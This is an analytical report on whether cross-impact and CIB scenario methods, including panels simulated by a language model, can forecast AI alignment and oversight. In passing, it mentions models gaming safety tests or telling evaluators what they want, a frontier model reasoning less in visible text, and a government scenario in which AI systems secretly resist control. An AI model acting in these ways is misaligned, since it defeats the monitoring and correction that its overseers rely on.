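Some cells may be impossible to judge. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of possible states of the world in 2040, which has 11 descriptors with 45 states between them and needs about 1,830 scores. The team reports that uncertainty could make it impossible to judge accurately how strongly a state would influence others, or in which direction. An ordinary matrix has no entry for "unknown", and if an expert enters 0 instead, the calculation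 treats it as "no influence".

### Testing experts on pairs

In a bachelor's thesis supervised by Salo, *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, Lyly (2020) tested how well people make such judgements. Five experts, working remotely, estimated the probability of individual outcomes and how much pairs of outcomes depended on one another. The process followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and receive feedback between rounds, so that no one can dominate the discussion.

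The experts also answered "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knew but they did not. Analysts can use these questions to check an expert's calibration, meaning whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should, and then give more weight to experts who do well.

The experts found it easy to estimate individual probabilities, and Lyly considered these estimates reliable. The experts also found it fairly easy to estimate probabilities for pairs, but their answers were mathematically impossible at first, and a program had to adjust them slightly. Lyly did not consider the estimates for pairs reliable because the experts were poorly calibrated on them.

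This is a bad sign for cross-impact methods, which depend on judgements about pairs. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from five people. They also gave multipliers rather than CIB scores, and researchers could not test CIB scores in this way.

An alignment study could still use seed questions. For example, before researchers publish an experiment on looped models, an analyst could ask the panel how much extra loops will reduce the monitorability of written reasoning. The analyst would then give less weight to experts who often predict such results badly. But someone who predicts experiments on small models well might be no better than others at judging what happens when AI does most AI research.

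### What to do when experts disagree

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew Ross and Alan Ross discuss the usual problems of human panels. Organisers choose a small group of experts, whose consensus may reflect the majority or a few dominant people, and rarely document dissenting views.

Majority decisions can produce a result that most of the panel rejects. Suppose three experts, whose scores are invented here, consider whether oversight keeps pace when AI does most AI research and interpretability is reliable. As before, a positive total means that it does.

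| | Effect of reliable interpretability | Effect of AI doing most research | Total | Oversight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expert A | +3 | -2 | +1 | Keeps pace |
| Expert B | +1 | 0 | +1 | Keeps pace |
| Expert C | +1 | -2 | -1 | Lags |
| Majority decision on each score | +1 | -2 | -1 | Lags |

Two of the three experts gave scores that imply oversight keeps pace, but the panel's matrix implies that it lags. Averaging the scores would give a total of about +0.3, which implies that oversight keeps pace. But averages can also mislead. In the previous section's example, averaging the two experts' disputed scores produces a tie that neither predicted.

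The analyst can avoid this by calculating the scenarios separately for each expert's matrix. Andrew Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, does something similar with several "regimes", each a different matrix that stays fixed for a whole run. If all the matrices lead to similar outcomes, the result is robust, and if they don't, it depends on whose view of the system is right. Ross adds that the analyst must keep all other settings the same, because they could otherwise cause the differences.

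Separate matrices show that a disagreement matters but not who is right. They also take a lot of work, because five experts would have to enter 5,940 scores between them. It would take less work to collect quick judgements first and look closely only at the disputed cells. If ten cells were disputed and each had two candidate values, a computer could easily calculate the scenarios for all 1,024 combinations.

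### What sensitivity runs can miss

Sensitivity runs, which repeatedly change the scores at random, usually treat the errors in the scores as independent. Suppose all eleven other descriptors influence oversight, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 1.7. But if the experts share an optimistic view of oversight and every score is 0.5 too high, the total is 5.5 too high. Fewer than one in 2,000 runs with independent errors would overstate the total by that much.

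Alignment experts may well share errors, because they have mostly read the same few experiments. An analyst could look for these errors by shifting all the scores for one descriptor in the same direction and recalculating. Neither kind of test can reveal a missing descriptor.

Written reasons help with a different kind of error. Suppose an expert gives automation a positive score for its effect on oversight "because it will give us better interpretability tools". The reason exposes double counting that would not be visible from the number alone. Reasons can also explain why two scores differ. In Ross and Ross's energy matrix, poor progress on emissions pushes governments towards stricter policy more strongly than good progress pushes them to relax it, because the panel found better evidence for the first effect. But a reason usually supports the sign of a score better than its size.

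### Panels simulated by a language model

Ross and Ross used a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate all five experts on that panel, which covered Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts' fields were policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context.

The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors and gave each of them three states. It then went through the matrix in batches to keep the text within what the model can process at once. Under the instructions, the experts had to state their positions, criticise one another and avoid agreeing too quickly. The model noted any dissent, but the experts had to agree on a single answer for every item. The finished matrix has 1,890 scores, each with a confidence level from 1 to 5.

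Ross and Ross kept the full transcripts, which come to more than 250,000 words. The transcripts also cover later workshops, in which simulated panels chose one pathway and turned it into numbers for energy models. Even if every word had been about the scores, the five experts would have shared only about 130 words per score.

In the calculations, scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. With normally distributed errors, a score of +1 would turn negative in about a quarter of draws at the lowest confidence and almost never at the highest. The standard deviations also grew over time, to one and a half times their starting size by 2050.

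Ross and Ross then made 10,000 runs, each with new random changes to the matrix, but all the runs started from one panel's scores. The panel also supplied the confidence levels and the size of the other random disturbances. If the model's confidence levels were too high, the results would look more stable than they should.

The paper does not report a second panel with the same instructions, so it is unclear whether the model would produce a similar matrix again. It also does not compare the scores with those of human experts. It gives no measure of agreement within the panel, since the rules required consensus. Agreement would mean little anyway, because one model simulated all five experts and they could share its mistakes.

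Ross and Ross mention that different models could act as the individual experts. This would probably make agreement more informative, although models trained on much of the same text may still make the same mistakes.

A simulated panel would be easy to repeat. Ross and Ross say their approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and that running several panels in parallel takes little extra effort. An analyst could run 50 panels on the same alignment question and see which scores vary. This would measure the model's consistency, a test that is rarely practical with human panels. To learn whether the scores are accurate, the analyst would still need seed questions or a comparison with experts' scores.

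Ross and Ross stress that their results depend on their setup, in which the panel received broad instructions and little guidance. They say human experts could improve the results by stepping in at any stage. They also warn that a consistent scenario can still make an incoherent story. They offer the method as an alternative or a supplement to existing ways of making scenarios.

They also describe how users can write the panel's instructions to steer it towards a particular family of scenarios. This is useful for exploring a question, but a company could use it to steer a panel on AI risk towards reassuring answers. Anyone relying on such a panel would need to see its instructions as well as its scores.

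The transcripts are supposed to make the process open to inspection, which Ross and Ross call a "Glass Box" standard. A reader can look up the argument for any score, but that argument may leave out something that affected the score, such as the wording of the instructions, as happened with the hints in Young's tests.

A simulated panel on alignment would raise a further problem, because a language model would be judging how well people can oversee language models. Ross and Ross do not discuss this use. Even if the model has no preference about how closely people oversee it, it might give the scores the evaluators seem to want, as some models do in tests.

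### Judgement and scientific validity

Critics have questioned whether any method can produce scientifically valid scenarios. Rosen's 2025 *Futures* article, "Problems with creating useful scientifically valid futures scenarios", addresses this subject. Andrew Ross cites it for the point that a single projected path, or a single range around it, is often not enough to inform policy. Decision-makers also need to know why outcomes differ.

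Ross separates the possible causes by using four types of run. The first adds a single large shock, the second uses alternative matrices, and the third draws the matrix at random to find outcomes that would be rare under the central scores. The fourth adds only random disturbances, for comparison. If an outcome appears only when the matrix varies, it depends on uncertainty about how the system works.

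This makes the results more informative, but they still rest on opinion. Ross warns against mistaking "elicitation for identification", which means treating collected judgements as if data had been used to separate an effect from other explanations. Ross and colleagues likewise describe consistent scenarios as the product of one panel's judgement rather than an estimate from observations. Andrew Ross also criticises parts of the CIB literature for using the method to appraise policies when the judgements behind it cannot support that.

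If Ross is right, a company could use an alignment matrix to look for dangers it has missed, but should not present the scenarios as evidence that a model is safe.

### Replacing opinion with measurement

ZIRIUS lets analysts take judgements from published research as well as from experts. AI researchers often test their models, so it might seem possible to fill in much of an alignment matrix from benchmark results.

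*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress in safety, found that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities. A higher safety score could therefore mean that a model is more capable or, as Cotra worries, better at gaming the test, without being any safer.

Even with a perfect safety benchmark, an analyst could not turn a correlation into a cross-impact score. Take four models from two companies, with invented results:

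| Company | Model | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Large safety team | Weaker | 70 | 85 |
| Large safety team | Stronger | 80 | 80 |
| Small safety team | Weaker | 40 | 65 |
| Small safety team | Stronger | 50 | 60 |

Within each company, the more capable model is less safe. Across the four models, the correlation between capability and safety is 0.84, but it is positive only because the company with the more capable models also has the larger safety team. An analyst might translate this correlation into a score of +3. If the two models from each company differ only in capability, the score for the direct effect should be negative.

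Indirect influence can also produce a correlation. In Weimer-Jehle's five-person example, an analyst who saw only that Tom's and Ray's opinions matched might enter a direct link between them and count the influence of the others twice. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so it cannot supply the separate scores a matrix needs for the effect of capabilities on safety and of safety on capabilities.

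Experiments that change one thing at a time give much better evidence of a direct influence. In two such experiments on the monitoring of written reasoning, Google applied a penalty to the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues varied the number of loops. But CIB requires knowing which influence is stronger, and these results can't be used to determine that because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures. Researchers could rank the two influences for at least one model by applying both changes to it and using the same test. Experts would still have to judge whether the ranking holds for the much more capable models that the matrix covers.

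## Can the methods handle order and speed?

Suppose that by 2030 AI does most AI research, interpretability tools are reliable and oversight keeps up with the systems. Researchers might have finished the tools in 2028, a year before companies handed most of their research to AI. Or companies might have handed it over in 2028, two years before the tools were reliable. In the second case, AI systems that nobody could check properly would have spent two years designing new models, and perhaps the tools themselves. Even an alignment technique that works as planned may be of little use if it arrives after the milestone it was supposed to prepare for.

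In a standard cross-impact matrix, these two histories are the same scenario, because the matrix covers a single period and each scenario has only one state per descriptor. *On the Future(s) of Energy Communities in the German Energy Transition* (Broska, Vögele and colleagues, 2022) notes that CIB itself has no time dimension. Probabilistic variants often have the same limitation. Gordon asks for the probability that each event will occur by some future year, but the early programs decided the events in random order, regardless of date.

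Researchers noticed the problem early. The subtitle of Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972) is "A Calculus for Sequence-dependent Events". Gordon recalls experimenting with Rochberg and Enzer on a version that used time series instead of "a slice of time". In 1972, Julius Kane published KSIM, which expresses each variable as a percentage of its maximum and adjusts it in every time interval. But in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (2016), Panula-Ontto found that the most widely used techniques could not easily represent time, and called this a significant drawback for methods used mainly for planning.

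The easiest remedy is to define states by the order in which developments happen. An analyst could add a descriptor with the states "reliable interpretability comes first", "AI does most AI research first" and "neither happens by 2030". Experts could then score the consequences of each order directly. This works for one critical pair but would not work for a whole matrix, because three developments can happen in six orders and five in 120.

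### Succession steps are not dates

In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) describe succession as a tool for finding consistent scenarios. They do not expect it to represent how a real system behaves, and they warn against reading the series of scenarios it produces as a history, even though the series looks like one.

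The earlier three-descriptor matrix on automation, interpretability and oversight shows why. With its original scores, it has a favourable consistent scenario (AI does most AI research, interpretability is reliable, oversight keeps pace) and an unfavourable one (AI does part of it, interpretability is partial, oversight lags). Suppose succession starts where AI does most of the research, interpretability is partial and oversight lags. Poor oversight pushes companies to automate less, while the extra research labour pushes interpretability to become reliable. The result depends on which change comes first:

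| Update rule | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change all inconsistent descriptors at once | Automation falls and interpretability becomes reliable; interpretability becomes partial again and oversight catches up; automation rises and oversight falls behind | Back at the start, in an endless cycle |
| Change one at a time, automation first | Automation falls | Unfavourable scenario |
| Change one at a time, in the order interpretability, oversight, automation | Interpretability becomes reliable; oversight catches up | Favourable scenario |

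The consistent scenarios are the same under all these rules, as Weimer-Jehle says they must be. But when all inconsistent descriptors change at once, six of the eight starting points end in cycles. When the analyst ranks the descriptors by speed and changes one at a time, the cycles disappear and each consistent scenario attracts four starting points. The starting state of the slowest descriptor then decides the outcome, but the matrix contains no information about which descriptor is slowest. If automation is slowest, starting with extensive automation leads to the favourable scenario, and if interpretability is slowest, starting with partial tools leads to the unfavourable one.

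Schweizer and colleagues found similar differences in a matrix that experts had filled in for population, income per person and education. Each variable can be low, medium or high, giving 27 scenarios. When the variables changed simultaneously, eight scenarios led to a cycle in which income and education alternated between low and medium. When they changed one at a time, the cycle disappeared, and Schweizer and colleagues suggest it was an artefact of the update rule. The number of scenarios leading to high population, low income and low education also rose from one to six. That outcome resembles what demographers call a "demographic trap". A reader who took these counts as a measure of risk would therefore judge the risk very differently under each rule.

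Succession can also undo changes that are permanent in reality. Schweizer and colleagues say succession makes sense only for reversible descriptors, and give a technological breakthrough as an example of an irreversible one. A company can assign less of its research to AI, but its models do not lose the ability to do that research. It is less clear whether advances in interpretability are reversible, because tools that work on today's models may not work on later ones.

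### Linking scenarios across periods

In *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019), researchers used CIB to represent trends that do not continue in a straight line. Broska and colleagues used this approach to build paths for German energy communities, in which citizens jointly produce renewable energy:

1. They chose the consistent scenario that best described 2020.
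2. They divided the time until 2040 into five-year steps.
3. They judged which changes of state were possible and which could happen within five years.
4. They removed scenarios that would require an implausible jump from the one before.
5. They chose a storyline, such as current trends continuing, and linked the remaining scenarios into paths that fitted it.

The model had 286 consistent scenarios, and the finished paths used ten of them. The matrix ruled out contradictory combinations, but the researchers relied heavily on their own judgement to choose a path. They limited the speed of only two kinds of change, in people's values and in the share of people producing energy, because ranking all the descriptors by speed would have been largely conjecture. An alignment study could hardly avoid such conjecture. Its researchers would need to judge, for example, whether interpretability can go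 from partial to reliable within a year, which is close to the question the study is supposed to answer.

In this approach, analysts may need a new matrix when a descriptor crosses a threshold, which they can't predict in advance. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes collecting all the matrices at once:

1. The analyst chooses the time spans and uses the same descriptors and states for all of them.
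2. Experts fill in a separate matrix for each span. An influence can be absent in one span and present in another.
3. The analyst finds the consistent scenarios for each span and uses succession to calculate their weights.
4. The analyst takes the scenario with the highest weight from each span and joins these into a chain.

This saves repeated rounds of consultation, although Zhao concedes that filling in all the matrices is the most laborious part. Zhao also says the chain can show the most probable path. That claim is too strong, because the weights are counts of starting points and depend on the update rule. In the automation example, the two consistent scenarios have equal weights under each of the rules in the table, so the last step could not be used to choose between them.

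Zhao recognises that ties can make a chain jump from an extremely good scenario in one span to an extremely bad one in the next. Zhao proposes giving preferred states extra weight or letting experts vote on the scenarios. Either would produce a smoother chain, but the smoothness would partly reflect people's choices.

Nothing carries over between the spans, which is a bigger problem for alignment. The analyst calculates each span's scenarios separately, so the chain could show good oversight in 2030 regardless of what unsupervised AI researchers did in 2028. Zhao gives no worked example that might show how to deal with this.

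### Shocks and paths

In the April 2026 work on shocks and disruptive drivers, Ross does carry results forward from one period to the next. The example uses the 15-descriptor energy matrix from the simulated expert panel and covers six dates from 2025 to 2050. Each run starts with every descriptor in its middle state. At each date, the program changes the most inconsistent descriptor and recalculates, repeating this until the scenario is consistent or it has made seven changes. The next period starts from the resulting scenario, even if it is still inconsistent.

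Random shocks enter the calculation in two places. Structural shocks change the scores themselves, as a discovery might if it showed that interpretability helps oversight less than experts had believed. Ross makes these shocks larger for stronger influences, multiplying each by

1 + α · |c| / 3

where c is the original score. With α at 0.3, a score of 3 gets a shock 30 percent larger than a score of 0 would.

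Dynamic shocks change the impact balances and leave the scores alone. An AI accident that temporarily pushed companies towards stricter oversight would be an example. Part of each shock persists into the next period:

ηₜ = ρ · ηₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here ηₜ is the disturbance in period t and uₜ is its new random part. In the runs with an uncertain matrix, ρ is 0.65, so 65 percent of a shock remains after one period and about 42 percent after two.

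Those runs also draw new scores in each period, with a spread that grows to six times its initial size by 2050. Of 500 runs, 14 (2.8 percent) ended with high emissions, compared with a share at or near zero in the other types of run. In a separate set of runs with an especially strong structural shock in 2030, an average of 43 percent of periods ended in an inconsistent scenario.

Both results depend heavily on the settings. The original matrix has one dominant consistent scenario, and Ross limits the changes per period because most periods would otherwise end in that scenario. A higher limit would probably reduce the 43 percent. The growing spread also has a large effect. If the least certain scores start with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier study of the simulated panel, the standard deviation reaches 9 by 2050 on a scale from -3 to +3. About three quarters of the draws for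 a score of 0 would then land on -3 or +3.

Ross did not run a full sensitivity analysis and calls many of the settings conventional or illustrative. "Dynamic" CIB is a way to explore what experts' judgements imply over several periods, and Ross stresses that it is not the kind of dynamic model that economists validate against data.

The program can switch to another matrix depending on the current scenario and the path so far. Ross describes this feature but does not use it in the example, though it would suit alignment well. An analyst could use one matrix if interpretability became reliable before AI did most AI research, and another if it did not. The two histories could then lead to different outcomes even if they reached the same state in 2030.

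The open-source software *PyCIB* (Ross, 2025) also supports threshold rules that change the matrix during a run. It can make a descriptor's state depend on its state in the previous period, which could prevent a capability milestone from reversing, and it lets analysts forbid particular combinations of states. However, experts would still have to choose the thresholds and estimate how the scores change.

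### A two-period alignment question

An analyst might ask whether interpretability will become reliable in time to help people oversee automated AI research. A simple analysis could cover two periods, 2027–2028 and 2029–2030, using the same three descriptors as before, each with two states.

Experts would first score how the descriptors influence one another in 2027–2028, which takes 12 scores if opposite states receive opposite scores. They would then score the same influences for 2029–2030, when interpretability might help oversight less because the AI models are more capable.

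They would also have to judge how the situation at the end of 2028 affects the next two years. For example, a company that has reorganised its work around AI researchers may find it hard to go back. Each of the three descriptors could affect all three in the later period, including itself, which adds 18 scores. The table compares this with the larger matrix, which has twelve descriptors with three states each. The counts are based on each group of scores adding up to zero.

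| Scores needed | Three descriptors, two states | Twelve descriptors, three states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influences within the first period | 12 | 792 |
| Influences within the second period | 12 | 792 |
| Effects of the first period on the second | 18 | 864 |
| Total | 42 | 2,448 |

At one minute per score, the larger model would take about 41 hours instead of 13. Experts could save much of this time by assuming that influences stay the same and that each descriptor's past state directly affects only its own future state. They would then need to add 72 scores to the original 792.

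The danger in the small example comes from extensive automation and partial interpretability occurring together in the first period, and even 42 scores would not fully capture it. An auxiliary descriptor could represent the combination, but experts would need to give six more scores for its effects on the second period, bringing the total to 48, four times as many as for one period.

Two-year periods may also be too long. If automated research accelerated as quickly as Chan, Winter and colleagues think possible, most of the acceleration could fall within a single period, and the model could not show whether oversight failed before or after the acceleration. Half-year periods would show more detail, but a separate matrix for each of the eight periods would require 6,336 scores in the larger model, even without scoring any effects from one period on the next.

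### When scores expire

If experts take months to fill in a matrix, some of their scores may be out of date before anyone uses them. A panel that rated written reasoning a reliable aid to oversight in spring 2026 might well have rated it lower in autumn, once researchers suspected that GPT-6 Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

Progress in AI doesn't automatically make a score outdated, because a score describes what would happen if a certain state occurred. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research should affect which starting scenario an analyst chooses, but it doesn't change what experts expect to happen if AI does most of the research. A score becomes outdated when new evidence changes the estimated strength of an influence, or when something the matrix left out changes. A matrix that already had a descriptor for silent reasoning would have handled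 Astra better.

Analysts can also revise a matrix cell by cell. With three states per descriptor, only nine of the 1,188 scores in a twelve-descriptor matrix describe the influence of one descriptor on another. If the experts wrote down their reasons, the analyst can search for scores that rely on an outdated experiment, ask for new scores and recalculate the scenarios.

This makes updating much less work than starting again, but nine scores are not always enough. An influence's strength matters relative to the others on the same target, and a new expert may use the scale differently from the original panel. Reviewing all 99 scores for influences on that target would be safer. Changing the definition of a descriptor's states takes even more work, since experts must reconsider 198 scores, covering both its effects and the influences on it.

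A small revision can also overturn the result, as changing one disputed score did in the automation example. A company relying on the old scenarios would need to know about the change quickly, so each published set of scenarios should include the date of its scores.

Ross notes that simulated panels have made additional judgements easier to generate, which would also help with revisions. But judgements from a language model trained before the latest experiments would not reflect the results unless the analyst supplied them.

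Another way to deal with old scores could be to raise each score's standard deviation every month until an expert confirms or changes it. This would adapt Ross's approach, which increases the uncertainty for periods further in the future.

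## What documented applications show

Users of cross-impact methods can check the resulting scenarios against the experts' own judgements, ask the people involved whether the scenarios were useful, or compare the scenarios with what later happens. Only the comparison with later events shows whether a method predicts well.

Several of the main scenario studies of AI did not collect estimates of how strongly one development would affect another, so they provide little evidence about whether a cross-impact matrix works for alignment. In climate research, cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis has been used to find a gap in a widely used set of scenarios. A study of engineering projects compared a cross-impact model's predictions with later events and found few errors, but without a baseline it is hard to tell how good that result is.

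### Advice to AI companies

*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, sorts ten techniques into "strongly recommended", "recommended" and "encouraged". Cross-impact analysis is only "encouraged", while causal mapping is "recommended" and the Delphi method is "strongly recommended". Their main reservation about cross-impact analysis is the effort, since collecting and analysing the judgements can take several months.

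Koessler and Schuett advise companies to ask experts for probabilities instead of scores from -3 to +3. They also share the concern that simulations may neglect rare catastrophes.

The suggested use is for a company to study its competitors before planning its strategy. The events would include other companies' model releases, new funding rounds and the founding of new companies. The analyst could test how releasing a model would affect the other events. These events do not include alignment techniques, although a company could add them.

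Koessler and Schuett illustrate a finished matrix with a 2016 study of humanoid robots by Kim and colleagues. The events in the matrix are advances in the technologies that such robots need, and some of these turned out to be much more closely linked than others. An alignment matrix would need a similar part for the links between capabilities, and separate rows and columns for the techniques that keep those capabilities under control.

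### A survey that rated each condition on its own

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a form of morphological analysis to study the future of AI. Koessler and Schuett cite the study as an application of cross-impact analysis, but its respondents never judged how one development affects another.

They divided the subject into 14 dimensions, such as capability, competition between developers, and AI safety techniques. Each dimension has three or four "conditions", which correspond to the states of a descriptor. They give the total as 47, although the conditions they list add up to 46. Choosing one condition from each dimension allows

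4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

combinations. The survey brought in 42 sets of ratings for the impact of the conditions and 79 for their likelihood. The respondents included AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online alignment forums.

Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, because they planned to deal with the connections separately. They then did so by averaging the likelihoods of the conditions. For example, human-level AI had an average likelihood of 51 percent and a takeoff driven by competition had 55 percent, so they gave the pair 53 percent.

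Averaging the ratings of two conditions cannot show whether they can coexist. One condition in the survey was that AI would stay about as capable as it was in 2022, and another was that it would become superintelligent within days. These contradict each other, but their ratings of 27 and 45 percent still average to 36 percent. The researchers removed inconsistent pairs, but the example they give is a condition paired with itself. Morphological analysis normally requires people to judge which pairs can coexist, so this study collected even less information about connections between conditions than the method usually does.

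In the last step, an algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, and the researchers developed four scenarios from the groups. The most dangerous scenario, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff, an arms race, power-seeking AI and a breakthrough within 20 years in a non-Western country. Respondents had rated the impact of the first three conditions, and of a breakthrough within 20 years, at 78 to 88 out of 100, among the highest ratings in the survey. They rated a breakthrough in the Asia-Pacific region at 66, compared with 20 for one in the United States or Europe. The conditions may have ended up in the same scenario because people were worried about each of them. CIB would have grouped them only if experts thought they supported one another.

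### Why a correlation of 0.84 is not a dependency

Kilian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between capability and safety techniques. They say this is because a system's power affects which safety strategies it requires. No respondent was asked about this dependency, although it sounds like the one an alignment matrix should contain.

The correlation comes from scores for whole dimensions, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of the conditions within each one. The dimension for safety techniques had three conditions:

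| Condition | Likelihood | Impact (out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current techniques also work for advanced systems | 42% | 34 |
| Advanced systems need new techniques, developed from first principles | 69% | 55 |
| Every advanced system needs a technique of its own | 53% | 76 |

Because the first condition is good for alignment and the third is bad, a high average for the dimension could come from confidence in today's techniques or from the belief that they will fail. An analyst could not tell from even a perfect correlation with capability whether to enter a positive or a negative score. Correlation also does not show which variable influences the other.

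The individual ratings are more useful than the correlation. Each of the three conditions describes how alignment techniques might respond to advances in capability, and respondents thought advanced systems were considerably more likely to need new techniques than to need only current ones. The likelihoods total 164 percent because people rated the conditions separately. An analyst would have to redefine the conditions so that exactly one could be true before using them as the states of a descriptor.

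Kilian and colleagues also found that respondents with only basic knowledge gave more scattered and extreme ratings, while those with more experience tended to stay closer to the average. The researchers suggest that experience favours moderate judgements. But experienced people may also share the same errors.

### Scalable alignment as a yes-or-no question

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank also known as CFG, came closer to the subject in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its scenarios are based on nine yes-or-no parameters, two of which are scalable alignment and automated AI research:

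- Scalable alignment means that someone knows a reliable way to give AI systems their developers' goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to provide accurate feedback.
- Automated AI research means that AI agents are able to make the whole research process at least three times as fast, whether or not companies use them for this.

CFG also used morphological analysis, partly because of its record in Norwegian security planning. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how Norwegian defence planners can use the method to divide all possible futures into non-overlapping classes. This aim differs from finding which developments reinforce each other.

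CFG's choice of parameters made its scenarios even less suitable for studying dependencies. From 25 candidates, the team looked for parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible, so that each would add something new. Someone building a cross-impact matrix would want to keep factors with strong links to the others.

In explaining these choices, CFG recorded some judgements about influence. It reasoned that a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors would have more time to invest in scalable alignment, so an analyst could enter a positive score for the effect of a large lead on alignment. CFG left out an abrupt takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, because it would mainly make misalignment more likely. In a matrix, this would be a separate descriptor with a negative effect on alignment. CFG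 used such judgements to decide what to leave out, but did not calculate their combined implications.

Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG's team looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and dropped combinations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. They also ruled out having neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research, reasoning that misalignment is less dangerous when AI is less capable.

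If CFG removed both pairs completely, the effect on the remaining combinations would be large:

| | Combinations with automated AI research | Combinations without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 256 | 256 |
| After removing an arms race without automated AI research | 256 | 128 |
| After also removing the pair with neither alignment nor automated AI research | 256 | 64 |

In all 64 remaining futures without automated research, someone has solved scalable alignment. CFG removed the others only because failure would matter less in them, so this pattern doesn't show that slow progress in capabilities leads to success in alignment. The filter mixes judgements about what could happen with judgements about what policymakers need to read. CIB would keep these separate, because the scores determine which scenarios are consistent and people then decide which of those deserve attention.

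Twenty experts in areas such as forecasting, Chinese AI policy and national security reviewed CFG's drafts for plausibility and gaps. Some of their comments changed the scenarios considerably. For example, the first draft assumed that the arms race would end in open conflict, and after the review CFG added a second ending in which the rivalry continues for a long time without war. CFG deliberately did not estimate how likely the scenarios were.

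Readers can compare part of the study with later events, however. For each scenario, CFG estimated future scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 1 represents a strong reference solution. The best average score in 2024 was 0.75, and CFG's fastest scenario had a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025. CFG presents these figures as illustrations, but they could help readers see which scenario the world is following. CFG also published estimates for the computing power used in training, but not for scalable alignment, so readers could track capability advances much more easily than progress in alignment.

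### The UK government's scenarios

The British government used a similar method to build its first AI scenarios in 2023, as the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains. More than 70 experts took part. The team chose five uncertainties, including capability and safety, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

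The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Alignment is part of "Security", where a high score means that AI systems do what people intend, stay under human control and reason in ways that people can understand, and that accidents and malicious use are less common and less severe. A single score cannot show interpretability improving while malicious use gets worse.

Two of the new scenarios show how little the level of capability may determine security by itself. Both have a capability score of 1, which still means much better AI than in 2026:

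| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best commercial ones, and attackers benefit more than defenders. An expert asked to judge how capability affects security would need to know who has access to the models. If access changes that effect rather than adding a separate one, the matrix needs an auxiliary descriptor.

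The stories also contain influences that a matrix could include. Alignment research suffers in both the slowest and the fastest scenarios. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 leads to investment cuts that hold back safety research. In Take-Off, the race between the United States and China pushes developers to neglect safety, and AI systems secretly resist control. A matrix with separate descriptors for funding and competition would let a reader ask what happens if governments pay for safety research during a slowdown.

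The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely the scenarios are. It reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that demand remains regular. This suggests that people find such scenarios useful, but the evidence comes from the office that produced them and does not show whether they led to better policies.

When the team reviewed the 2023 scenarios three years later, they judged that the original uncertainties were still broadly right, though they made labour displacement a separate uncertainty and adjusted some others. But they rewrote every scenario and all the supporting evidence, and redefined the ends of the scales. If an alignment matrix aged the same way, its list of descriptors might last several years, while its state definitions and many of its scores would need replacing.

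### Testing climate and energy scenarios

CIB has a much longer record outside AI. ZIRIUS names energy, climate and sustainability research as its typical fields. Like alignment, these fields involve technology, politics and public attitudes.

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler used CIB to test a set of emissions scenarios published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Researchers around the world used these scenarios, which were built around four main storylines about how population, the economy and technology might develop. Schweizer and Kriegler scored the storylines for internal consistency and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of these developments.

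The four IPCC storylines differed widely in consistency. The analysis also showed that the set had too few scenarios in which development relies heavily on carbon. This is probably the best evidence that CIB can find something experts have missed. Many specialists had worked on or used the IPCC scenarios, so the gap was not simply due to a small group running out of ideas.

However, the test compared one set of judgements with another, and the scores in the matrix could be wrong. The result still gave climate researchers a reason to study a type of future that the published set had neglected.

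An analyst could test AI scenarios in the same way. The British exercise of 2023 would be a good candidate, because the experts voted out eight combinations that the team had already found coherent. The vote favoured diverse and informative scenarios. A matrix could show whether the experts' own views about cause and effect supported any of the eight more strongly than the five they chose. If one of the eight combined rapid progress in capabilities with slow progress in alignment, policymakers would want to know that it had been dropped.

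Climate researchers later used CIB while they were still developing the successors to the IPCC scenarios. They surveyed 25 experts to find the factors that make it hard to cut emissions or adapt to climate change, and settled on 13. They then used judgements from 19 expert interviews or questionnaires to rank about 1.5 million combinations by consistency, and examined the top 1,000. A matrix for alignment would probably be a similar size, so this at least shows that researchers can collect enough judgements for one.

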